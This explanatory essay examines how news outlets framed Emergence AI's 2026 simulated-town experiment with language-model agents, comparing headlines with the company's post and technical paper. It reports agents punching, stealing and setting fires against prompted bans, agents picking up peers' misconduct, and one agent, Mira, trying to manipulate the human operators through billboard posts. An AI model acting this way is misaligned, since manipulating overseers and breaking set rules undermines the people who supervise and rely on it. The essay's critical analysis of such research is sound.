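# Media framing of Emergence AI's virtual town experiment

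## The experiment and what Emergence AI published on 14 May 2026

Emergence World is a computer simulation of a small town whose residents are AI agents. Each agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions, carries them out with software tools and keeps a memory over time. Emergence AI, a New York company that builds agents for businesses, ran five copies of the town in March and April 2026, each for up to 15 days. It described the results in a blog post, *Emergence World*, on 14 May.

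In some of the towns, the agents punched and robbed one another and set fire to buildings. In two of these towns, all ten agents died. One agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own deletion. The Guardian covered the experiment the day Emergence AI published it, and *Emergence coverage*, the company's online collection of press cuttings, lists 47 pieces, including reports by the BBC World Service, Fortune and VICE. Editors variously presented the experiment as a doomed romance with arson, a ranking of AI models, and a warning about drones and weapons. Judging these stories requires knowing something about what the company built, what it counted and what it had to sell.

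### How the town worked

Emergence AI ran five separate copies of the town, which it calls worlds. Each had ten agents and more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The clock and weather followed New York City's, and agents could read live news and search the internet. Stanford's Smallville of 2023, the best-known earlier simulation of this kind, ran for a few simulated days in a closed environment and used one company's model for every character.

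The agents acted in turns. Before each turn, the software assembled a prompt, the text that a language model reads before it responds. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper that the company's researchers released in June, reproduces these prompts. Each prompt combined fixed instructions with the agent's current situation: its memories, its relationships, who stood nearby, and its needs on a scale from 0 to 100. The model then picked one of more than 120 tools, for actions such as walking, sending messages, keeping a diary, publishing blog posts, hugging and running code. Some tools worked only in certain places, so an agent had to walk to the library to do research.

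Each agent's energy drained constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. To recharge, it had to go home and spend ComputeCredits, the town's currency. Each agent began with three credits. New credits came from a recurring contest in which agents presented their recent achievements and their peers voted on who deserved a grant. An agent could also beg credits from a neighbour or steal them. A successful theft took everything the victim held, up to ten credits.

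Any agent could put a proposal to the town. The designers' constitution required 70% of all agents to vote for it, so in a full town of ten the proposer needed six other votes. A separate AI administrator carried out approved proposals, which could amend the constitution, add a tool, create a new agent or remove an existing one. An agent could therefore vote for its own deletion.

All five worlds used the same ten role descriptions, several of which encouraged hostile behavior. The "conflict mediator" had the job of manufacturing conflict, and its description listed physical confrontation as one possible method. The intelligence specialist's instructions included "Take what you can, broker secrets". Flora, the resource strategist, could use resources to "destabilize rivals". These descriptions make it less surprising that violence broke out, but because every world received them, they alone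 cannot explain why one world was more violent than another.

### Rules against crimes, and tools for committing them

According to Emergence AI, every world explicitly prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and the hoarding of resources. The texts that Akkil and colleagues reproduced are less strict than that suggests. The town's constitution began with five articles, on amendments, civic participation, contribution, identity and the economy, and none of them forbids any of these acts. The bans on violence and theft appeared in the same passages of the prompt that introduced them as options, and the ban on arson appeared in the description of the arson tool.

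One of each agent's needs was Influence, which ran down over time. An agent could restore it by getting a proposal accepted, writing a good blog post, or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", the first of which was punching. The next sentence of the prompt described physical violence as criminal, so the designers both offered a reward for violence and prohibited it. The arson tool's description similarly called arson an extreme crime but still allowed it, though only for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

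Akkil and colleagues write that they included the three criminal tools to create moral dilemmas and see whether agents would use them. A model might treat the word "criminal" as a limit on what it may do, or it might equally treat it as a fact about a fictional place and the arson description as a stage direction. The crime count therefore can't show whether a model is breaking rules or playing a part it infers from the prompt.

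The company varied the language model between worlds. In four of the five worlds, all ten agents ran on the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash from Google, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI or GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. The fifth, the mixed world, had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. To keep the long runs affordable, the researchers used "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions instead of the vendors' flagships. Each agent's prompt also named the model it ran on, which could have led agents to behave in line with their model's reputation.

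### The results

The most widely repeated figure was the number of crimes. The software counted a crime each time an agent carried out a punch, a theft or an arson. It did not count failed attempts, threats or lies.

| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 (all dead after about four days) |
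| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 (all dead within seven days) |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 of 10 |

The totals are hard to compare directly because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's 683 crimes over 15 days and Grok's 183 over roughly four days both come to about 45 a day. Gemini's total is larger because its agents survived longer. Most of the crimes in the Gemini world were physical conflicts. Verdict, a technology news site, reported 507 of them, along with 111 arsons.

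GPT-5-mini's agents committed very few crimes because they did very little, and they failed to take even the actions that would have kept them alive. The Claude world was also peaceful, but its agents were active. They cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, which Emergence AI itself interpreted as rubber-stamping with hardly any real dissent.

The mixed world's count is the least certain of the five. It rose until 8 April, then levelled off at 352 when seven of the ten agents died, but a later breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues' paper adds up to 237.

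### What the company concluded

Emergence AI drew five "broader implications" from the experiment. The most important is about what the company calls normative drift, in which an agent changes its conduct to match the agents around it. Claude agents committed no crimes in a world of only Claude agents but turned to intimidation and theft in the mixed world. The company concluded that safety is a property of a whole ecosystem of agents, and that testing a model in isolation will miss part of the danger. The idea is plausible and would matter a good deal if it held up, but the evidence is thin because the June paper traces the Claude agents' misconduct to a single agent, Kade, and three acts.

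Two of the other implications concern Mira. One is its vote for its own deletion, which the company presented as a milestone for research. The other is that Mira began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects, posting on the town billboard to see whether it could manipulate them. The company described this as an awareness of the simulation's limits that it had not explicitly programmed. That is true, but turning from the other agents to the humans was only a short step beyond Mira's instructions. Its role was "behavior analyst", and it was told to run social experiments, set up trust tests and spread strategic information. Every prompt also included a promise of secrets to uncover in Emergence World "and beyond".

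The company also argued that agent societies hit tipping points rather than decaying gradually. After a tipping point, it said, coordination either takes hold completely or collapses at once, perhaps too fast for a human monitor to step in. The Grok world fits this description, but the Gemini world reached neither full coordination nor collapse, since all ten agents were alive on the last day and crimes were still accumulating.

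The last of the five is a trade-off between creativity and stability. Gemini's agents produced the richest conversation and the most crimes, and the company suggested that models built for creativity may be "structurally predisposed" to instability. The company based this claim about a whole class of systems on a single world.

In the post, the company also took the mixed world's intermediate results as a hint that variety among agents "may partially mitigate runaway escalation". But seven of that world's ten agents were dead when the crimes levelled off, and nothing in the post rules out the possibility that crime levelled off because fewer agents were left to commit it.

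### The two disclaimers

Emergence AI attached two qualifications to these findings, and both bear on nearly every headline that came later.

The company ran each configuration several times and published figures from one "representative run" per world. It wrote that individual numbers varied between runs but the general character of each world stayed the same. It did not give the number of runs, the range of results or its method for choosing the representative run, so readers can't tell whether 683 is a typical figure for Gemini or near one end of a wide range. If the general character was stable, the broad contrast between an orderly Claude world and a Grok world that died within days would hold across runs. Readers can't check that stability, because the logs released with the June paper cover only the representative runs.

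After listing the five implications, Emergence AI wrote, "We do not present these as causal claims about the underlying models." The company offered them as examples of what its platform can measure. The disclaimer is odd because several of the implications are worded as causal claims. For example, saying that an agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers implies that the peers caused the change.

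Satya Nitta, the company's co-founder and its chief executive at the time, was less reserved in an interview with Shivam Mishra of Verdict. Mishra asked how anyone could know the differences came from the models and not from the prompts, the tools or the environment. Nitta answered that the company had held everything else constant, which gave it a "strong basis" for saying that the model played a major role. He added that the research was early and that prompts, memory and incentives matter too.

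Nitta has a point about the design, since changing one factor and fixing the rest is the standard way to isolate a cause. A gap as wide as 0 to 683 crimes is also unlikely to be pure chance. But the comparison can only show how the four models respond to this particular prompt, with its reward for punching and its theatrical arson tool. The company did not test whether the models would rank in the same order under another prompt.

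### The remedy, and who sells it

The company ends the post by arguing that future autonomous systems need "formally verified safety architectures" as a foundational layer. It wrote that over long periods, agents explore the boundaries of their environment and sometimes find ways around their guardrails, and that "purely neural approaches" offer no reliable way to stop them.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification in every possible state, whereas ordinary testing checks only a sample. *Agentic AI for Enterprise Needs Much More than LLMs*, a blog post Emergence AI published before the May results, gives an example. A user asks an agent for all customer subscriptions that were active in the last quarter of 2024. The agent writes a database query that runs without errors and returns plausible rows. A verifier compares the query with a formal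 definition of "active" and finds a counterexample, a subscription that ended in June 2022 but would still appear in the answer. The agent rewrites the query, and the proof then succeeds.

Something similar could work in the town, because the software can block any tool call a model makes before it takes effect. Emergence World already blocked voting outside the town hall. A comparable check on the arson tool would have prevented every arson in all five worlds. Akkil and colleagues make this argument themselves, and it is a good one, but it applies less well to conduct that nobody can specify exactly. A rule against manipulating other agents, for example, is harder to turn into a check than a rule against setting buildings on fire.

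However, none of the five worlds ran with such a safety layer. The agents broke rules that the designers had written into prompts but did not enforce. The experiment did not test how well a verified system would have done over the same 15 days.

Emergence AI markets what it recommends and has begun to deploy it. Its home page, *Building verified autonomy for mission-critical enterprise systems*, offers businesses "formally verified, risk-managed agent networks". On its company page, *Building the verified control layer enterprise infrastructure depends on*, the firm says that control is the defining challenge in computing today and that it exists to solve it. AI Engineer's *Emergence*, an outside profile last checked in August 2026, reports that the company licenses its agents to customers, charges extra for customisation and combines language models with a formally verified control layer.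 Its work on semiconductor manufacturing was then in advanced pilots. According to VentureBeat, IBM Research veterans founded the company, and it has raised more than $97 million.

The company had already called formal verification "not optional" for business agents before it published the experiment, in the blog post with the subscription example. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and a firm that sincerely believes in verification would be likely both to build it and to study what happens without it. But the company didn't mention its own products in the 14 May post, so a reader who didn't know its business would take the closing paragraph for a disinterested finding.

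### The post as a frame

*Framing* (Entman, 1993), which aimed to give communication scholars a common definition of the term, describes framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though it need not do all four. Entman's example is American coverage of foreign news during the cold war, which presented a civil war abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended US support for the other side.

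Framing can influence people even when every statement is true. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble, but only 22% did when the same programme was described as leaving 400 to die. Entman concludes that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, because people judge using the considerations in front of them. He also thinks journalists can follow all the usual rules of objective reporting and still pass on the frame of whichever source is most skilled at supplying one.

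The 14 May post contains all four elements. Emergence AI defines the problem as agents drifting away from their rules when left running for weeks, and short tests failing to catch this. It attributes the drift to the agents themselves, citing their models, the other agents they interact with, and the general limits of neural networks. It says little about the designers' own choices. The post discloses that agents could commit arson and lists punching among the tools, but it does not mention that punching restored an agent's Influence.

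The moral judgement comes mostly from the choice of words. When the log showed that a program had called a function named "punch_agent", the company reported a crime. Claude's agents were "peaceful", a "safe" agent picked up "unsafe norms", and Mira's deletion was "voluntary". These words are convenient, and any account of the experiment, including this one, uses some of them. They also turn log entries into characters with virtues and vices, which are far easier for a newspaper to write about.

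The proposed remedy is formal verification, but other remedies would fit the results about as well, such as removing the reward for punching, stating the prohibitions once and plainly at the top of the prompt, or not giving agents an arson tool. A reader could also define the problem as badly designed incentives, and the same 683 crimes would then count as evidence about the town's designers.

The company framed the experiment more sharply in its statements to the press than in its post. The post calls Mira's vote a milestone, while Verdict quoted the company calling it the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate". The post does not mention drones, but Nitta told the press that relying on language models alone was a fundamentally flawed approach in a world of "humanoid robots, drones and vehicles". Verdict printed these statements with the crime figures but left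 out the single representative run and the sentence about causal claims.

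## The first retellings: Channel 4 News, Modernity and ZeroHedge

Emergence AI's post is dated 14 May and carries four names, including Nitta's. Channel 4 News, a British television news programme, posted about the experiment on X the same day, at 13:18 UTC (9:18 a.m. in New York). That time is calculated from the ID number in the post's address, which Emergence AI lists in its press cuttings, because X bases each ID on the time of posting. A day and a half later, two more websites had run the story, which by then included a detail that nothing in the company's publications supports.

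### From X to ZeroHedge

Channel 4 opened its post with five short sentences, reporting that ten AI agents had spent 15 days by themselves in a simulated town, where they made laws and then broke them. It reported that two had entered "what researchers describe as a romantic partnership" and set the town on fire, and that one had voted to delete itself "based on a rule it had…", where the version embedded on other websites breaks off. The opening sentences don't name the company or the models, and they mention only one town.

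Modernity News, a website that raises money through the British commentator Paul Joseph Watson, covered the post within hours. Its article *AI Bots Placed In Virtual Town For 2 Weeks Go Apesh*t* (2026) opens with a close paraphrase of Channel 4's sentences, credits Channel 4 for a warning about drones and weapons, and embeds the post. Modernity added an ending where Channel 4's text breaks off, writing that the agent voted for its own deletion "after hallucinating an entirely new rule".

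Most of the remaining facts match the company's post, which Modernity linked to. They include the 120 tools, the New York weather, the ban on theft and violence, Claude's 332 votes and the death of Grok's agents within four days. But the post doesn't name the buildings that burned or mention an "Agent Removal Act" or a farewell message, all of which Modernity reported. These details most likely came from the Guardian. ThePrint's *What happens in a world run by AI?* (2026), a feature on an Indian news site, credits the Guardian for the removal act and for a quotation from Nitta that Modernity printed without saying where it came from.

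Modernity also added material unrelated to the town: a service through which AI bots rent humans, an entrepreneur whose agent supposedly built itself a face overnight, British teenagers who use AI for therapy, and worries about Chinese AI infiltrating American technology. This is what Entman calls selection. Each item may be accurate, but together they present one company's simulation as the latest in a series of unsettling AI stories.

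Modernity didn't mention the GPT-5-mini world, where ten agents died after committing only two crimes, a result that fits badly with a story about bots running wild. It gave no crime totals for the Gemini and mixed worlds, and it left out both of the company's disclaimers, about the representative run and about causal claims. It did include Claude's zero crimes and told readers that the models had produced "sharply divergent outcomes in parallel runs", so anyone who read past the opening could learn that there was more than one town.

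ZeroHedge (2026), an American financial and political blog, reposted Modernity's article under the same headline at 21:45 New York time on 15 May. The repost reproduces the full text, including Modernity's appeal for donations, and adds only ZeroHedge's house pseudonym, Tyler Durden. Nothing suggests that anyone at ZeroHedge checked the story against the company's post. A reader who saw both versions could easily have mistaken them for separate reports.

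A day later, News Anarchist (2026) rewrote the story under the same headline and opened by claiming that the US government "has quietly allowed" AI systems to operate autonomously while they break their own rules. Emergence AI describes no government role in its post or paper. News Anarchist also wrote that the mainstream technology press had "barely registered" the experiment, although the Guardian and Channel 4 had both covered it two days earlier.

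### Decrypt, Malwarebytes and "Bonnie and Clyde"

Other outlets told much the same story more calmly that week. Decrypt, a cryptocurrency and technology news site, used the headline "AI Agents Turn to Digital Arson, Crime in Shared Virtual World: Study", which Emergence AI lists along with a copy on Yahoo. This headline makes clear that the fires were digital and that the story is based on a study, while Modernity's mentions the virtual town but not a study. Even Decrypt's more careful headline describes a single "Shared Virtual World", though, when there were five towns.

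On 21 May, the security company Malwarebytes published *Researchers left AI agents alone in a virtual town* (2026), by the journalist Danny Bradbury. It starts from the same image of ten agents alone in a town, but then explains that there were five worlds with ten agents in each. It also reports that the researchers forbade theft and violence and then gave the agents the tools for both to see what would happen, which Modernity's readers had to work out for themselves.

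Bradbury's article also has weaknesses. It places Gemini "somewhere in the middle", although Gemini's 683 incidents were the highest total of any world. It also counts self-deletion among those incidents, although the software counted only punches, thefts and arsons. Like Modernity, it goes beyond the experiment, but the material it adds is more relevant. For example, it cites the AI Agent Index, a survey by several universities, in which only 13 of 67 documented agent developers provided any safety policy information. Malwarebytes also has a commercial interest, and the page ends by inviting readers to download its software.

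According to Malwarebytes, the Guardian "dubbed them AI Bonnie and Clyde". The original Bonnie and Clyde were a couple who robbed and killed people across the American Midwest and South in the early 1930s, until police shot them dead in an ambush. The label evokes a couple, a crime spree and a bad end. The Italian newspaper *Il Giornale* also used it in a headline about Mira and Flora, "le agenti AI" who loved each other and set fire to the city.

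### Mira and Flora

Mira, the behavior analyst, and Flora, the resource strategist, both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. In the retellings, they fell in love, lost faith in the town's government, burned down part of the town and broke up, and Mira then voted for its own deletion. The company's records support most of these events, but some of the words used to describe them mean less when applied to software than they usually do in a newspaper.

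Akkil and colleagues explain in their technical paper that an agent uses a tool to declare a relationship, choosing another agent and one of 20 labels, such as collaborator, rival, best friend or romantic partner. The romance began when Mira and Flora each labelled the other a romantic partner. From then on, an agent's prompt could show the relationship at every turn, with a level of trust and a count of past interactions, so the label could keep shaping what the model wrote.

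alphai.cz (2026), a Czech blog, wrote that the two became a couple "without any instruction". No one told these two agents to pair up, as far as the published prompts show. But the prompts told every agent to use physical interactions, "hug, kiss, flirt", because these are more memorable than words, and kissing and flirting restored an agent's Influence just as punching did. A romance somewhere in the town was therefore a fairly likely outcome. In its May post the company didn't call the pair a romance and wrote only of a breakdown in "relationship stability".

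Modernity, Malwarebytes and ThePrint all say the pair then set fire to the town hall, the seaside pier and an office tower, and all connect the arson to the pair's despair at how the town was run. Some evidence supports the idea that government was failing. Akkil and colleagues report that agents in the mixed world voted more than those in any other, but that the share of votes in favour was close to 55%, the level below which they speak of gridlock. A proposal needed 70% to pass, so many must have failed.

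How much damage a fire did is unclear. Akkil and colleagues list the arson tool's effect as "Destroys building", but according to the description shown to the agents, a building burned for four hours, and during that time everyone had to leave and nobody could enter. Flora burned the town's library twice, so at least some buildings seem to have reopened. Even a four-hour closure could matter, because a fire at the town hall suspended voting and a fire at an agent's home could stop the agent from recharging.

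The retellings say little about who the victims were. Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed world, lost its home to Flora's fires twice. On the tenth day it told Flora, "You burned 27 buildings. And I'm still here", and then stole from Flora twice. The company based its finding of normative drift, which Modernity reported as "cross-contamination", on these three acts. Retaliating against an arsonist is narrower than what Malwarebytes described as picking up the local habits.

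Akkil and colleagues break down the mixed world's crimes by agent:

| Agent in the mixed world | Violence | Thefts | Arsons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora (Gemini) | 77 | 9 | 28 | 114 |
| Mira (Gemini) | 66 | 11 | 25 | 102 |
| Anchor (Gemini) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| The other seven | 14 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| All ten | 158 | 24 | 55 | 237 |

The pair committed 216 of the 237 crimes, or 91%, and 53 of the 55 arsons. On this evidence, the Guardian's label was more apt than anyone outside the company could have known in May. But most of the pair's crimes were assaults, which the retellings hardly mention.

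The counts are unreliable. The violence column seems to include threats, since Kade's single entry there matches its one act of intimidation. Akkil and colleagues attribute 28 arsons to Flora in the table but 56 elsewhere in the paper. Their narrative fits the higher figure better because, if Kade was right about 27 buildings by the tenth day, the 12 they report for the twelfth day would already take Flora past 28. With either number, Mira and Flora account for nearly all the fires.

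Anchor ran on the same model in the same town as Flora and Mira, and its role was to manufacture conflict, yet it committed only three crimes. This may be partly because Anchor did less of everything, but crimes made up only 0.6% of its actions, compared with 7.8% of Flora's and 3.1% of Mira's. Akkil and colleagues argue that rates of wrongdoing follow the underlying model, but the model can't fully explain the differences within this town. The relationship at the centre of the retellings may have mattered, although one couple in one run is very little evidence.

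### The vote and the diary

Emergence AI reported that Mira "cast the decisive vote for her own removal" after governance and the relationship had broken down. In its diary, Mira called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". According to Modernity, Malwarebytes and ThePrint, its last message to Flora was "See you in the permanent archive". The town had an archive where agents could publish and search records, so the line may have been less mystical in context than it sounds in a news story.

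Journalists supplied the motive. Malwarebytes wrote that Mira voted "when the guilt set in", and ThePrint wrote that Mira was sad and decided to commit suicide. The diary line is about agency and coherence and expresses neither guilt nor sadness. A model might well produce such abstract language for a character who analyses behavior professionally. The company has published only this fragment of the entry, so readers can easily imagine a feeling behind it.

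Most of the coverage gave too little weight to the word "decisive." If all ten agents were alive when Mira's vote brought the proposal to the 70% threshold, six others had already backed the removal. The company hasn't said how many were alive at the time, but even in a smaller town, the threshold would have required most of the other agents' votes. The event was closer to an expulsion that the target agreed to than to a suicide. Channel 4's opening sentences describe one agent "voting to delete itself" and don't mention the other voters.

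The commentator reamby observed in *The World that deleted itself* that the self-deletion tends to appear near the end of articles as "a kind of ...". Modernity's article, for example, quotes the farewell message, follows it with a one-word paragraph, "Creepy", and moves on to Claude's voting figures.

### One town or five

"10 AI agents alone in a virtual town" fairly describes the mixed world, where the romance, the fires and the vote most likely took place, but not the experiment, which compared five towns with 50 agents in total. A reader who knows of only one town will naturally conclude that AI agents behave this way when people leave them alone, and won't know that ten Claude agents, given the same roles and the same arson tool, set no fires.

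The same compression happened where nobody had an obvious reason to sensationalise. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with machine-written summaries. Its 14 May entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), describes a single experiment "in a persistent virtual world", whose agents ran on "models like Gemini and Grok" and committed arson, theft, violence and self-deletion. The summary omits Claude's crime-free world. The OECD notes that entries do not represent its official views, but later researchers may look first in a database of incidents.

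The agents were also "alone" only in the sense that no human supervisor stepped in. Besides the administrator that carried out approved proposals, the software ran three other AI systems in the background. One wrote a daily newspaper, one rejected poor blog posts and one reviewed code. ThePrint credited the agents with writing newspapers, but the first of these systems wrote them.

### Who wrote the removal rule

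Modernity gave two incompatible accounts of the rule within a few paragraphs. It wrote in its opening that Mira hallucinated the rule, but later that Mira voted "under a drafted 'Agent Removal Act'". The Guardian, as ThePrint quotes it, reported that other agents were so concerned about the pair's behaviour that they "autonomously drafted" the act, and that the self-deletion was possible only because of the act.

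A hallucinated rule cannot explain how Mira died, because the administrator removed an agent only after a proposal to do so had passed. Emergence AI also states on the project's GitHub page that agents can die "from energy depletion or governance vote". Someone therefore submitted a real proposal, and enough agents voted for it.

This also weakens the Guardian's phrase "only possible". From the start, the designers had built in the power to remove an agent, and any agent could have proposed using it on the first day. The quotation fits whether the act was the removal proposal itself or a general law that the agents passed beforehand and then applied to Mira.

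Neither the company's post nor its technical paper mentions a removal act by name or identifies who wrote it. The proposal and voting records would show who wrote it. Akkil and colleagues write that they are releasing these records, but in mid-June the GitHub page still marked the full tool-call data "Coming Soon". The statement that worried neighbours wrote the act therefore rests on the Guardian's report, and probably on what the company told the newspaper.

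The word "hallucinating" may have come from the company's own label for the Gemini world, "shared hallucination". Akkil and colleagues use it for a town whose agents keep up elaborate stories with no basis in the recorded state of the world. A writer in a hurry could have attached the word to Mira's rule. It could equally have come from the part of Channel 4's post that the embedded version cuts off.

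### Which world the couple lived in

The company's post doesn't specify in which world Mira and Flora met, and several writers guessed. alphai.cz set the whole story in the Gemini-only town. AI Governance Lead, a Substack newsletter, wrote that "the Gemini world produced the most dramatic story". Malwarebytes didn't say so outright but told the story directly after giving the Gemini world's crime total, which suggests the same setting.

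The mistake is easy to make because all five towns had the same ten characters, including Mira and Flora. The Flora in the Claude world proposed a tax on inactive agents, which passed. The Flora in the Grok world robbed Anchor within 90 minutes of the first punch, and the Mira there begged for credits, claiming to be dying, while she held about 15. Both characters ran on Gemini in the Gemini world and in the mixed one, so "two Gemini-powered agents named Mira and Flora" describes either pair.

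The population figures rule out the Gemini world as the setting for Mira's removal. All ten agents there were alive at the end of the reported run, and Akkil and colleagues found that none of the five towns ever added an agent who could have replaced her. Seven of the ten agents in the mixed world died, so Mira could have been one of them, and the crime table shows a Mira and a Flora there who set fires on a scale that matches the story. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), a Chinese report from June, also places the pair and Mira's decisive vote in the mixed world. ThePrint tells the story immediately after introducing that world.

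The published figures cover only one run of each world, so the anecdote could in principle come from an unpublished run of the Gemini world. But nothing in the post suggests this, and the anecdote fits the mixed world's records so well that it much more likely comes from there.

The mix-up has a limited effect on a reader's opinion of Gemini. Gemini agents broke rules in 5.3% of their actions in their own town and 4.2% in the mixed one, so they were violent in both. The mix-up is more misleading about the Gemini world, where ten agents fought for 15 days and nobody died, despite the arson.

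### Laws and rules

The early retellings got much right. Outlets consistently reported the buildings, the vote and the farewell message, and Modernity copied the Claude and Grok results accurately. Channel 4, as Modernity relayed it, acknowledged that the experiment was a simulation. The central claim that agents broke explicit rules is also correct, since agents in four of the five worlds committed acts that their instructions had called crimes. ThePrint overstated this when it wrote that "all of them defied strict rules", because the Claude world had no recorded crimes.

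Channel 4's "They wrote laws. They broke them" makes a different claim, that the agents broke their own laws. The designers set the rules against punching, theft and arson. The agents did write laws of their own, adding 15 articles to the constitution in the mixed world, 12 in the Gemini world and 32 in the Claude world. But Akkil and colleagues point out that their count of new articles does not measure whether agents obeyed them. Modernity's version, that the agents drafted their own laws and "then promptly violated them", may be true of the mixed world, but the company has not published the comparison that would show it.

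## Unilad Tech and the words "unhinged" and "disturbing"

Unilad Tech, the technology site of Unilad, a British publisher that built its audience on social media, published its own version on 15 May, the day ZeroHedge reposted Modernity's article. In the headline, the site called the experiment "unhinged", in quotation marks, and the results "deeply disturbing". Emergence AI's press list gives the second phrase as "very disturbing", so the wording seems to have varied.

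The Unilad Tech article is much calmer than its headline. Most of it reports how the worlds scored for voting, exploration and public writing. Akkil and colleagues define exploration as the share of buildings that at least three of the ten agents visited, and public writing as the number of blog and billboard posts. The mixed world came first on both, with full coverage of the town and 360 posts, even though seven of its agents died. Few people would find such scores disturbing. The article leaves out the romance and the fires, which might have justified the headline and which Channel 4 and Modernity had already reported.

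It isn't clear whom Unilad Tech is quoting when it puts "unhinged" in quotation marks. Headline writers use such marks either to attribute a word to someone or to distance themselves from it. The word does not appear in Emergence AI's post, but a reader could easily assume that a researcher said it. Grammatically, "unhinged" describes the experiment, which would make it a comment on the town's designers, though most readers will probably apply it to the bots.

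### Three claims in the article

Unilad Tech called the ten agents "models". The experiment used four models in total, and in the Grok world all ten agents were copies of the same one, with different role descriptions and memories. All ten died within days, but this proves less than it would if they had been separate models, because it was closer to one system responding ten times to slightly different instructions than to ten systems agreeing.

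The site also wrote that Grok was on pace to soar past Gemini, but the two worlds averaged almost the same number of crimes per day. At its average rate, Grok would have reached 686 crimes by the end, three more than Gemini.

A better argument for the claim is that Grok's agents started faster. Akkil and colleagues ran an AI classifier over every logged action, and by 1 April, the fourth date in the log, it had flagged 315 actions in the Grok world and 131 in the Gemini world. These counts include failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes, so they are well above the official totals, but the gap is large. Gemini's agents then sped up, from about 33 flagged actions a day over the first five dates to about 71 a day after that. The company's May post included a graph of cumulative crimes, and someone comparing the start of the two lines could reasonably have thought crime was rising faster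 in the Grok world. It is impossible to know whether Grok would have stayed ahead, because all its agents had died.

Unilad Tech's third, smaller mistake was to write that the Grok and ChatGPT worlds put nothing into the shared record. Akkil and colleagues use "shared record" to mean blogs and billboard posts, and they count 18 posts in the Grok world and 12 in the GPT-5-mini world. They write that these two worlds "barely registered", so "nothing" only slightly exaggerates the company's own view. But the comparison again ignores how long each town lasted. Claude's agents published 249 posts in 15 days, which was almost 14 times as many as Grok's agents in total but less than four times as many per day.

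### Where the words came from

Unilad Tech's headline is the only one on Emergence AI's press list that contains "unhinged" or "disturbing". More than a dozen other headlines mention crimes, theft or setting fires. The list is the company's own selection and leaves out Modernity's article, so it probably understates how crude the coverage was. Still, it suggests that most of the alarming vocabulary came from the company.

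In its post, Emergence AI counted "crimes", called the Gemini world the "most violent", wrote of GPT-5-mini's agents "perishing" and labeled Mira's case "Self-Termination". The sentence under that label is more careful, describing an agent "voluntarily participating in its own termination". Some of these words had already appeared in the agents' instructions. The prompt included a warning in capital letters that each agent would die if its energy reached zero, and the tool descriptions classed the three acts as illegal or criminal.

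The outlets added their own reactions. Modernity used the words "apesh*t", "bizarre" and "creepy". In late May, Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* described Grok as overseeing a "crime spree". It also compared the project to SimCity, a computer game about running a city, which reminds readers that nobody got hurt. Several editors referred to *Lord of the Flies*, William Golding's novel about schoolboys who turn violent on a desert island.

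A third group of words describes feelings. Six headlines on the press list mention love, five of them in languages other than English. ThePrint's headline describes agents who fall in love and "kill themselves", though the company reported only one such vote. The Brazilian site Olhar Digital put "suicídio digital" in quotation marks. AI Governance Lead, the newsletter that placed the couple in the wrong world, called Mira's vote an "act of remorse".

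The table compares some of these words with what the software recorded.

| Word | Who used it | What it corresponds to in the records |
|---|---|---|
| "Crime" | Emergence AI, then most outlets | A successful punch, theft or arson |
| "Die", "perishing" | The prompt and the company's post | An agent's energy reaching zero |
| "Self-termination" | Emergence AI | A vote for the agent's own removal |
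| "Romantic partner" | The designers' list of labels | A label that one agent gave another |
| "Fall in love" | ThePrint and others | The same label, plus whatever the agents wrote to each other |
| "Remorse" | AI Governance Lead | Nothing in the published diary fragment |
| "Creepy", "unhinged", "disturbing" | Modernity, Unilad Tech | Nothing, because these are the writer's judgements |

Akkil and colleagues' prompt required every agent to end each turn by calling a tool with a two- or three-word phrase for its "current emotional state", and gave examples including "quietly content" and "mildly annoyed". The logs must therefore contain many statements of emotion. A journalist could accurately quote an agent's entry of "deeply sorry", but it would be weak evidence that the agent felt anything, because the agent had to enter some emotion every turn.

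### Do these words mislead?

The main argument against this vocabulary is that it implies a motive behind a program's output. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that describing AI in human terms helps produce the misperceptions that AI hype depends on. It also cites earlier work on how such language affects people's moral intuitions, their trust and whom they hold responsible.

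The company's measurements count successful calls to three software functions as "crime", but people who read the word in a headline associate it with things such as intent, guilt and a victim. Akkil and colleagues partly concede this in their paper, describing "criminal events" as an imperfect proxy for the social concept.

Shifting from one sense to the other can have practical effects. For example, the OECD's incident monitor lists the arson and theft as "harmful behaviors", although no person lost money and the buildings existed only in software. Listing the experiment as a hazard could still be reasonable, since it might provide evidence about future risks, but a reader has to work out that the harm was simulated.

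Language about motives has caused scares before. In February 2026, some news accounts suggested that AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, had asked for an encrypted channel to talk privately. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reported a comparison with an earlier alarm over bots that had supposedly built a "secret language". In both cases, people were frightened by the idea that the bots wanted to hide something.

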